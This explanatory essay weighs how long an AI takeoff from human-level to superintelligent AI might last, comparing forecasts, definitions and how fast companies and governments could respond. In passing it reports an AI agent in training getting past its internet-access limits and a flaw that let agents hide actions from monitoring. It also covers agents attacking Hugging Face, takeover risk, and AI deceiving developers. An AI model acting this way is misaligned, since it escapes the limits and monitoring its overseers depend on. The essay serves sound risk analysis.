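Uneven progress causes a similar problem. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each account for half of the cost, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by 45%, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the first process became free, training would only be twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on the second. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI gets better at whatever is holding it back. An acceleration that lasts six months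 may therefore be a temporary spurt, though a big enough spurt could still be dangerous.

In their METR note, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say they don't think the evidence for any of these bottlenecks is overwhelming, and they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". Some of the most useful numbers aren't public. For example, Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend running AI for their own research.

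### Does the loop need to be five to ten times stronger?

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam gave a more sceptical estimate in September 2026, calculating that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies, and to become able to improve itself without human help. But he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

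Naam's best evidence comes from OpenAI's figures on how often its models completed research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. Naam estimates that on METR's tests, a recent OpenAI model would reach 80% on tasks of up to about four hours, which is 16 times as long. He admits that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

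Naam also notes that July's results were similar to the seven-month average. This is a problem for Tadepalli's capability estimate, which assumes that AI takes over research work at the rate implied by METR's tests. If AI's horizon on real research tasks has barely grown, capability may be a tighter constraint than efficiency. Seven months of data from one company can't establish this, especially if its researchers gave the models harder tasks as the models improved.

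Other writers disagree about how to extend the trend. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an economic model by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and show that each unit of progress has taken more resources than the last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research is similar to mathematics, where AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to reportedly solving a Millennium Prize problem this year. A forecast that assumed steady progress from AI's mathematical ability in 2023 would have been too low, and an estimate based on how much AI helps researchers today could be wrong in the same way.

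Naam's multiple is also much higher than the 1.7 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold. If the loop's strength doubled every year, it would cross the threshold in about nine months on Cunningham and colleagues' figures, and in two to three years on Naam's.

Noahpinion lists the absence of any sign of accelerating progress among Naam's main arguments, but Naam wrote his essay before METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast as before, and guesses that AI is responsible for most of the increase. Naam's other arguments are largely unaffected, since the task data come from OpenAI, not Anthropic, and METR didn't show that returns to research have stopped diminishing.

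The assessment doesn't replace his five-to-tenfold figure either. METR measured how fast capability rose at a company whose computing power was still growing, whereas a self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating without that growth. AI's contribution to research is probably larger than it looked in September, which would lower his figure, but METR's published findings don't show by how much.

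## How long do forecasters now expect the takeoff to last?

Forecasters' median estimates for the length of the takeoff range from about one year to about ten, partly because they define its start and end differently. Many of the best-known forecasts from late 2026 predict only when some milestone will arrive, not how long the takeoff will last.

### The AI 2027 forecast, stage by stage

The most detailed forecast of a short takeoff was published alongside *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a story about AI companies automating their own research. In the story, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, according to Scott Alexander's summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later.

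Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) separately estimated the length of the takeoff in *Takeoff Forecast*, assuming that a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For each stage, they estimated how long people would need without help from AI and with a fixed stock of chips. They then estimated the progress multiplier at the start and end of the stage and ran simulations in which it rises from one value to the other.

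| Stage | Time at human pace (median) | Progress multiplier | Median dates | Gap between dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5, rising to 25 | March to July 2027 | 4 months |
| SAR to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25, rising to 250 | July to November 2027 | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250, rising to 2,000 | November 2027 to April 2028 | 5 months |

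That adds up to 118 years of progress at human pace in about 13 months.

A superhuman coder does the coding work of a company's best engineer 30 times faster, and the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies for every human researcher. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is better than an SAR by twice the gap between a company's median researcher and an SAR. Superintelligence outdoes the best human professional by a similar margin at every cognitive task.

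Kokotajlo and Lifland base their estimate for the first stage on what a superhuman coder might still lack. They give a 15% chance that it lacks nothing and is already an SAR, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for AI, and a 25% chance that it only needs new training environments, which would take people about two years to build. Otherwise they expect about five years, either because the training needs much more computing power or because of a scientific obstacle, such as AI needing too much data to learn to be a scientist.

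The superhuman coder's multiplier is 5, although Kokotajlo and Lifland think coding would go about 100 times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and interpret the results. Four years of progress would take almost ten months with a multiplier of 5 and two months with a multiplier of 25. Since the multiplier rises during the stage, the simulations give a median of about four months. Four forecasters from another group, FutureSearch, put it at between six and seven months.

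The later stages contain most of the progress and most of the uncertainty. The 80% interval for how long the last stage would take at human pace runs from 2.4 years to a million years. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence starts in June 2027, three months after the superhuman coder arrives, and ends after 2100. With a range that wide, the one-year median is not very informative, and the forecast includes a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

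The length of the takeoff again depends on where it starts. The median forecast is 13 months from the superhuman coder but nine from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). The story itself is faster than the median forecast, with superintelligence arriving nine months after the superhuman coder.

### A later date and a longer takeoff

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which starts the takeoff at an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff. After that, the speed depends mostly on "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. If AI's taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, progress keeps accelerating even without more chips. In some runs of the model, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence in months. In others the acceleration dies out,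 and superintelligence has to wait for more computing power.

With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year, and 43% in under three years. He raised these to 30% and 60% because he thought the model left out important sources of speed, such as AI automating chip design and production, and AI researchers switching to work that needs fewer experiments. His median was therefore between one and three years, longer than the earlier forecast's median of about one year from a similar milestone.

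Lifland expected a faster takeoff than the model did, but he adjusted its timeline to be later, moving the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Kokotajlo said he didn't trust the model that much on timelines and trusted it even less on takeoff speed.

The group's next two updates mostly concerned arrival dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly in August and changed their forecasting method. They had relied on METR's time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to look at how much AI speeds up software engineers. They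 subtracted one from the speed-up, so that 1.5 times as fast counted as 0.5, and projected how often that number would double.

### What METR's report changed

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected an SAR in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. The update came five days after METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

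The forecasters took METR's estimates to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is about five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

They tried several ways of turning this into a date:

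| Method | When an SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in AI's help with research per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if better software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
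| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold effect | February 2027 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The February date is especially sensitive to METR's estimate because it relies on only the runs that reach 1.7 in November. In those runs, AI already has good research taste, which in the median run matched a median researcher's by September. If METR's figure is too high, these are the wrong runs to keep.

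If AI is still responsible for 80% of the rise, its effect would be only about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range, where the acceleration is 1.3. When the authors assumed that AI's effect had already reached 1.2 in May and rose to 1.7 by November, their model gave later dates, because AI's contribution would then be growing more slowly. If the effect was only 1.2 in November, the dates should be later still. The authors said they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, but doubted these would undermine their main conclusions. They also hadn't worked out why their earlier model was wrong.

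These forecasts are of arrival dates, but they also imply something about the time between an SAR and TED-AI. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything could do AI research, so TED-AI shouldn't come before an SAR. If both arrive in 2027, they are less than a year apart. Ignoring the small chance of an SAR before 2027, each author must give at least a 35% to 65% chance that AI goes from SAR to TED-AI within a year. This doesn't show how long they expect AI to take to get from TED-AI to superintelligence.

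The definition of SAR has also changed. In 2025, an SAR had to work 30 times as fast as the best human researcher, in 30 times the numbers. In the November post, SAR is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. That looks like a lower bar, so an SAR in July 2027 would mean something different in the two forecasts.

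Mowshowitz puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". He thinks anyone who rules out superintelligence in 2027 is clearly mistaken, but he also worries that some people have started treating it as the baseline. If Lifland's probability of an SAR in 2027 were, say, 55% and Mowshowitz's were 45%, they would barely disagree, even though only Lifland would consider it more likely than not.

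### Has Christiano changed his mind?

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 post made him the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff, gave three public talks in November 2026 as part of the Hinton Lectures. He had led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but he was speaking for himself. He said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to 12 months. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance of a takeover would be about even. He expected the actual chance to be lower, but added that no model or historical comparison would let anyone calculate such a number.

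Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people would be unable to stop them. His prediction is therefore about both what AI will be able to do and what it will try to do, so someone could agree with him that AI will soon be powerful enough to take over and still think a takeover is unlikely.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the idea that a government could be overthrown within months as an outlier, even among people who worry about AI takeover. Most of them think such extreme risks are more likely a few years away. The article reports that they used to place the worst risks perhaps a decade away, so Christiano is at the early end of a group whose forecasts have all moved earlier.

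Christiano's 2026 warnings are hard to reconcile with the takeoff he predicted in 2018, when he expected world output to double over four years before it first doubled in one. If output grows by about 3% a year until the end of 2026, it would have to grow by more than 80% in 2027 to complete a four-year doubling by the start of 2028. If AI took over in 2027 and output doubled the next year, the takeoff would therefore almost certainly count as fast by Christiano's rule. It could still count as slow if the economy took several years to catch up.

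Christiano may not have moved as far as this suggests. A forum reply that seems to be his had already put the chance of a fast takeoff at 40% to 50%. And his current case relies on his 2018 argument that weaker systems would show the problems first. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the attack unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. People who expect a sudden jump generally don't expect such clear warnings. But a warning one year before the danger is much less useful than one ten years before.

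It's harder to tell whether Christiano now expects a shorter takeoff. His three years start in November 2026 and end with AI in control, whereas a takeoff starts when AI reaches human level. The 2018 rule doesn't set a length either. He thinks progress will probably get much faster within the next year or two as AI automates AI research, and that this could soon lead to billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything. That would fit a takeoff of months or one of two or three years.

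### Alexander's estimates of ability and use

Scott Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, but his own estimates are much slower. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and puts a 50% chance on it by 2034. Alexander then estimates the time from AGI to four later milestones:

| From AGI until… | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
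|---|---|---|---|
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Under 1 year | Under 4 years | Under 10 years |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year | Under 2 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |
| AI does at least half of knowledge-work jobs | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | No estimate |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | Under 50 years |

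He calls the time until AI does half of the jobs the "diffusion gap". Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster than the PC did at the same stage, so he guesses ten years. Regulation could make the gap longer, although he notes that it has delayed Waymo, the self-driving car company, by only about five years. A company that adopts computers has to hire an IT department, but AGI could shorten the gap by doing that work itself and training the company's employees.

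Because four years is less than ten, Alexander thinks AI will most likely surpass human geniuses before ordinary companies finish adopting human-level AI. He also thinks people could lose the ability to stop AI before it spreads widely, for example if it became superhuman at persuasion.

Ten years may seem a long time for AI to become able to advance technology by a century in one year, if one takes self-improvement seriously. Alexander's reason for the long timeline is that inventors need many people working with existing technology before they can see what to build next. If each new level of technology takes more than a year to spread, even an extremely intelligent AI can't get through a hundred levels in a year. But he doesn't think this settles the matter, since humanity already discovers more in a year than it did in a century around 4000 BC.

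AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine learning conference, makes the stronger claim that nothing a company achieves in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. The speaker, who leads a team at Princeton University, takes recursive self-improvement seriously and says it could overturn his general view of AI as a normal technology.

### Are real tasks too messy?

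Ramez Naam, who earlier estimated that the self-improvement loop was far too weak to sustain itself, objects to the data behind the short forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that real research is messier than the tests. The length of the research tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would imply. Data from Google also suggest that AI can handle only much shorter tasks than the forecasts assume.

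This is a serious problem for forecasts that rely on time horizons, as the December 2025 model did. It matters less for the November forecasts, most of which extend other trends. Some of those trends, such as the speed-ups that staff report, have weaknesses of their own, and the central one still relies on test scores from Anthropic. Naam doesn't estimate how long the takeoff will last. If he is right, the superhuman researcher will arrive later, but progress afterwards could still be quick.

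### Different facts or different milestones?

| Forecaster | Start | End | Interval | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Median 3 years | 2023 |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Median about 1 year | April 2025 |
| Lifland, for the AI Futures Project | Automated coder | Superintelligence | 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years | December 2025 |
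| Kokotajlo, for the AI Futures Project | None | Automated coder | Arrival date only: mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | TED-AI | Arrival dates only: SAR likely in 2027, TED-AI 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Christiano | The date of the lecture | AI takeover | Arrival date only: high risk within 3 years | November 2026 |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | Median 4 years | Undated |
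| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI does half of them | Median 10 years | Undated |

Some of these forecasts hardly conflict. Davidson's three-year period ends at about the level of TED-AI, where Alexander's four-year period begins. Someone could accept both and expect about seven years from 20% automation to AI that outdoes human geniuses. The Princeton speaker and Kokotajlo could also both be right, since the speaker is talking about jobs and Kokotajlo about ability.

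Alexander and the 2025 takeoff forecast disagree about how fast AI will improve, not just about which milestones to use. The forecast starts from a superhuman coder, which is probably easier to build than Alexander's starting point, an AI that can do 90% of knowledge work. It ends at superintelligence in every cognitive task, which is harder than his endpoint of beating the top geniuses in 90% of fields. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore expected AI to make more progress than Alexander does, in about a quarter of the time. Their estimates would be further apart if they used the same milestones.

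The forecasters disagree mainly about whether a shortage of computing power would hold back a huge number of AI researchers. Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his thinking, and says he can't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that chips won't be the limit. That is partly why he preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. Lifland now expects an SAR in 2027, which may be a reason for Alexander to move his AGI date earlier, but not necessarily to shorten his four-year estimate.

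Naam and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how much real research AI can finish without help, which companies could measure. Naam says Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's. If Anthropic did, and its AI turned out to struggle with long research tasks as much as OpenAI's does, an SAR in 2027 would look much less likely.

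## Does self-improvement over months count as a sharp takeoff?

A takeoff that lasts months would be too quick for some of the people who need to respond to it, but not for others. A company can stop a training run within hours, whereas a legislature may need years to pass a law and get someone to enforce it. The case for calling a takeoff of months sharp relies on the slower group, and goes roughly like this:

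1. A takeoff is sharp for someone if it ends before they can respond.
2. Many of the people and institutions that would need to respond take longer than a few months.
3. For them, a takeoff of months is therefore as sharp as a takeoff of days.

Put as a formula, a takeoff is sharp for a given actor if

response time > time available

Response time is how long the actor needs to notice the change, decide what to do and do it. The time available runs from the first sign the actor could act on until action would no longer make a difference. This period can be longer or shorter than the takeoff. For example, an eight-month takeoff could leave 20 months to respond if clear signs appear a year before it starts, but only four if they appear halfway through.

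Step 3 also assumes that an unfinished response is worth nothing. Suppose a government needs two years to set up an inspectorate for AI companies. After eight days it would have almost nothing, but after eight months it might have some staff and access to a few companies. That would help a little, though perhaps not enough to change the outcome.

The argument has no standard source, although parts of it appear in several places. The closest to a full statement is by a commenter under *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, who cares most about the time between "wakeup" and the arrival of AI systems that could take over the world if they wanted to. Wakeup is when AI becomes capable enough for senior government people to take the prospect of superintelligence seriously. Between those two points, governments could take unprecedented action and still affect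 the outcome. The commenter doesn't say how many months would be too few.

### The same eight months under different definitions

Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030 and all of them in January 2033, then reaches superintelligence eight months later. If those eight months contain as much progress as ten years at the old pace, progress is 15 times as fast as before.

Two writers from 2026 would give this takeoff opposite labels. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, describes the classic "fast takeoff" view as one in which AI becomes vastly superhuman within months of automating AI research. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses "fast" for anything from minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" for months to years. The other definitions add to the confusion:

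| Definition | What it counts | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Eight months, plus the time since AI matched an ordinary adult | Moderate |
| LessWrong, from human level | Eight months | Hard |
| LessWrong, from 20% of tasks | Three years and eight months | Soft |
| Davidson | Three years from 20% to 100% of tasks | None, but equal to his median |
| Cotra | Months from automated research to vastly superhuman AI | Fast, if physical technology then leaps ahead too |
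| Luuk | Eight months | Slow |
| Christiano | Growth in world output | Slow if output doubles over four years before it doubles in one |
| AI Impacts | Ten years of progress in eight months | A jump of 9.3 years, just too small to count as moderate |
| Response time | Time available to each actor | Sharp for some actors and not for others |

Luuk, who works at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, chose such a short limit because he was answering Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose fast takeoffs last days or weeks. His arguments against a "fast" takeoff might all succeed without making an eight-month takeoff any less likely, which someone who read only his conclusion could easily miss.

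Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress at the pace of human researchers these fields would make in each calendar year once AI could do all of their thinking. In the fast view, physical technology changes little while AI is improving itself, then makes centuries of progress within months, weeks or even days. Even in the slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable "within a matter of years". She suspects that many people who worry less about AI expect no takeoff at all, even if they expect something called AGI very soon.

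### Who could respond within eight months?

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 gives some idea of how quickly a company can act. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an AI agent in a training run bypassed the limits on its internet access on 20 September. While looking for information about someone who had written a blog post, the agent found a gap in the system that looks up web addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot.

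The training run didn't stop automatically as expected, which caused confusion about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Within a week, OpenAI had also paused all other training of its most capable models, as well as their evaluation and tool use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company tightened its security and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The whole response took 11 days.

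An eight-month takeoff leaves time for about 22 responses of that length, while a five-day takeoff might have ended before the wider pause began. But this incident was fairly easy to deal with, because the agent was seeking help with a search task and OpenAI's monitoring caught it. Being able to stop a training run within hours helps only if the company notices a problem. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though the two organisations hadn't verified this.

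A commenter under the LessWrong post joked that even a takeoff of days would leave plenty of time for hypersonic missiles to destroy all of Meta's data centres. The serious answer was that there would be time "only if you know the takeoff is happening".

Outsiders would probably notice faster AI progress later than the company would. OpenAI, for example, resumed training 22 days before announcing it on 23 October. If AI progress became 15 times faster, AI would advance as much in 22 days as it previously did in about 11 months, so an official who relied on company announcements could be that far behind.

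The table compares OpenAI's response times with those of some slower responses. The times for training a new model, passing a law and negotiating a treaty are assumptions, as is the generous premise that every response starts on the first day of the takeoff.

| Response | Time needed | Five-day takeoff | Eight-month takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company stops one training run | Hours | In time | In time | In time |
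| A company pauses all its most advanced training | Up to a week | Possibly too late | In time | In time |
| Developers train and test a corrected model | Three months (assumed) | Too late | In time | In time |
| A legislature passes a law and a new regulator enforces it | Two years (assumed) | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Governments negotiate a treaty with inspections | Five years (assumed) | Too late | Too late | In time |

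Legislatures can act much faster in an emergency. In 2008, the US Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed. But the Treasury already existed and could start spending the money. A law that depended on a new regulator would take longer to have any effect.

A legislature might also start long before the last eight months. If officials take the prospect of superintelligence seriously in January 2031, a year after AI passes the 20% mark, they have two years and eight months, which is enough for the two-year law. If they wait until May 2033, they have four months. The same takeoff is therefore sharp for the legislature only if officials wait. The claim that months are always too short treats human-level AI as the first sign anyone could act on, which is probably its biggest weakness.

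The signs may be hard to recognise, though. Lifland and colleagues forecast AI progress professionally, yet METR's November report on Anthropic overtook forecasts they had made less than three months earlier. Three months is more than a third of an eight-month takeoff, and officials who follow AI less closely could easily take longer to change their minds.

They would also face more than one problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. It also argues that not everything depends on whether people align AI, and that they should prepare for a wider range of challenges. A legislature might need to deal with several of these in a single session. Cotra makes the related argument that slowing AI down could give people a year or two to absorb technology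 from 2100 before they had to deal with technology from 2200.

### What happens to a rival three months behind?

Progress can also be too fast for a rival to catch up. If two companies follow the same path, the gap between them at any moment is

gap in years of progress = lead in years × progress multiplier

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its rival when its AI reaches human level. Three months into the takeoff, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in 3.75 years at the old pace, and its rival is only starting. The rival is still three months behind, but the gap in what their AI systems can do is 15 times as large as it was before the takeoff.

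In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord says that self-improvement would make a winner-take-all contest more likely by widening the gap between a leading AI and one a few months behind. Cotra says the first country to develop AGI could "probably" impose its will on all the others if a six-month lead in AI becomes a lead of centuries in weapons technology. That condition would be hard to meet. If AI progress becomes 15 times faster, a six-month lead amounts to seven and a half years of progress at the old pace. This might be enough to break into a rival's computers, but turning it into weapons centuries ahead of everyone else's would require physical technology to advance much faster than AI had.

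The lead might not last, either. Suppose it consists of a fixed stock of secret ideas that the rival would need three months to discover at the old pace. If the rival also does research 15 times as fast, it can find them in six days. To stay three months ahead, the leader has to find new ideas faster as well, and keep them secret. If most useful ideas come from published research, general progress will shrink the lead. Theft could remove it. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and maybe the model.

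How sharp a takeoff is for rivals also depends on how long it lasts compared with the leading company's head start. If takeoff takes five days, a company with a one-week head start would finish before its rival started. If it takes eight months, the company would need a head start of more than eight months to do that, and with only three months the two takeoffs would overlap for five. So for rivals, a takeoff of months is usually less sharp than one of days. In an analysis published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly argue that a slower takeoff could give competitors time to catch up, which would preserve more of the existing balance of power. They don't think it's clear that having several competing AI powers would be better overall, but it would make the world less dependent on a single AI system working properly.

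But competition could make companies respond more slowly. With a multiplier of 15, a company that paused for 11 days would lose about five and a half months of progress at the old pace. OpenAI gave up far less than that in September. A company that could stop its training within hours might spend weeks arguing about whether it could accept the lost progress, especially if it thought its rivals would continue.

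### Could people learn from earlier models?

One objection to treating months like days is that months leave time for warnings. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a chatbot to ignore its rules. Today, developers can patch a jailbreak in the next version of the model. They could keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to fix every weakness of this kind before deployment, because the AI could become too powerful to modify safely before a fix was ready. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about testing AI systems slightly below human level to see how they respond.

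If each generation of models takes three months, an eight-month takeoff gives developers two chances to find and correct a flaw, while a five-day takeoff gives them none. Anyone who says that takeoffs over months and over days are equally sharp has to explain why this difference doesn't matter.

The best reason to count self-improvement over months as sharp is that each generation would be so different from the last. If progress were 15 times faster, a generation that took three months would contain 3.75 years of progress at the earlier pace, which is more than the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4. A fix that worked for one model might not work for the next. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI. He may be right about harms that take months to show up, such as effects on politics or employment. But he overstates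 the problem for flaws that testers can find within a week, which might include a model's attempt to deceive its developers.

People would have more to learn from in the years before human-level AI than in the last eight months. The forum post *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff seems likelier to go well but isn't safer in every respect. People would get more practice at governing AI, but their institutions might already be struggling to keep up when the dangerous period began. Astral Codex Ten predicts that a slow takeoff would offer many opportunities to affect what happens, but that nobody would really be in control.

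### Would safety work speed up as well?

If AI can do research, it can also do safety research. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that automation should help people understand, monitor and control AI as well as make it more capable. Companies don't want to sell agents that cheat or are easy for attackers to manipulate, and many safety improvements depend on the same engineering as capability improvements. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, adds that every leading AI company's safety strategy already relies on increasingly capable AI. The author thinks that without that help, making AI safe would be much harder and perhaps impossible.

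If safety research sped up by the same factor as everything else, calendar time would be the wrong measure of the time available for it. The eight months would contain ten years of safety research alongside ten years of capability gains. If safety research became only five times as fast, the eight months would contain about three years and four months of it, and if it didn't speed up at all, they would contain just eight months of it.

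Ord expects self-improvement to speed up work that creates risks more than work that reduces them. He says technical safety research, deliberation inside companies, and society's ability to understand and respond could all fall behind. People who expect safety to keep up mostly mean technical research, where AI can do more of the work. A computer can check within minutes whether a new monitoring program catches more attacks, but it can't so easily check whether a company's board has made a wise decision or whether voters accept it.

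Even some technical work is hard to speed up by adding more researchers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that a slower takeoff lets people do more safety work serially, with each project building on the last one's results. A thousand AI researchers can examine a thousand possible flaws at once, but if one experiment depends on the result of another, they still have to wait for that result. Faster AI would shorten the wait, unless the experiment consists of watching how people use a model for three months.

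People also have to be able to trust the AI that does the safety research. Ord worries that a single misaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. If they're right, the extra safety research would come from systems whose own safety is in doubt, and people would need time to check it.

One commenter under the LessWrong post guessed that Christiano might think people could learn so much from early AI systems that a later period of rapid progress wouldn't seem fast to them, even though it would seem fast to us if it came today. The commenter was sceptical, because alignment may be extremely hard and won't necessarily progress along with AI's other abilities.

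There is little evidence about which side is speeding up more, and METR's assessment of Anthropic covered only capabilities. Routine safety engineering will probably speed up a lot, and human decision-making very little. If so, people might have plenty of time in eight months to build a better monitoring system but still be far from agreeing on who should control it.

### How much would physical work slow the takeoff?

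Luuk argues that a huge advantage in intelligence needn't produce rapid results, because AI still has to test its ideas. In his simulation, an AI picks hypotheses to test. A number β, between 0 and 1, represents its intelligence. With probability β it picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are useful, then

chance of picking a useful hypothesis = β + (1 − β) × r

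Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. If half of the hypotheses are useful, the superintelligence picks a useful one about 1.7 times as often as the researcher. If only one in a hundred is useful, it does so about 8.3 times as often. With these values, the ratio can never exceed nine, however hard the problem is.

Intelligence doesn't make the tests any shorter in this model. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory instead of on a computer, even an AI that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4. In the laboratory version, the superintelligence was 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary researcher, which is almost the maximum possible, but it still took far longer than it would have on a computer. (The two versions also differed in how rugged the problem was, so test length may not explain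 the whole gap.)

The simulation assumes, rather than shows, that AI couldn't speed up the tests. The ninefold limit exists because Luuk assumed that an ordinary researcher already goes straight to the best hypothesis a tenth of the time. A real superintelligence might think of hypotheses that no person would have considered, design quicker experiments or replace some of them with computer models. Luuk also accepts that physical delays offer much less protection when all of the work is digital, and both AI research and hacking largely are. AI could therefore go from human level to superintelligence in eight months even if the medicines it invented took years to test.

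*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* objects to a different claim, that society would change overnight. It predicts that AI models will improve faster, but argues that using them throughout the economy would still mean dealing with courts, regulators, old computer systems and cultural resistance. It also notes that people can limit the speed of a process even when AI has automated 95% of it. By Amdahl's law, such a process could become at most 20 times as fast.

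This limit affects how much time people have to respond. To reach a multiplier of 15, AI developers would have to cut the steps that still run at human speed to less than 7% of the original time. Those steps include people reviewing results and deciding whether to continue. These reviews slow the takeoff but give people a chance to notice problems, and a company in a hurry would have good reason to remove them.

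Physical bottlenecks could also make the takeoff easier to see coming. In Cotra's slow view, AI can't improve itself explosively until it has automated physical work, such as making the chips it runs on. People would then see signs of the takeoff in the physical world before AI could fully automate science. If software alone is enough, most of those signs would come too late to serve as a warning.

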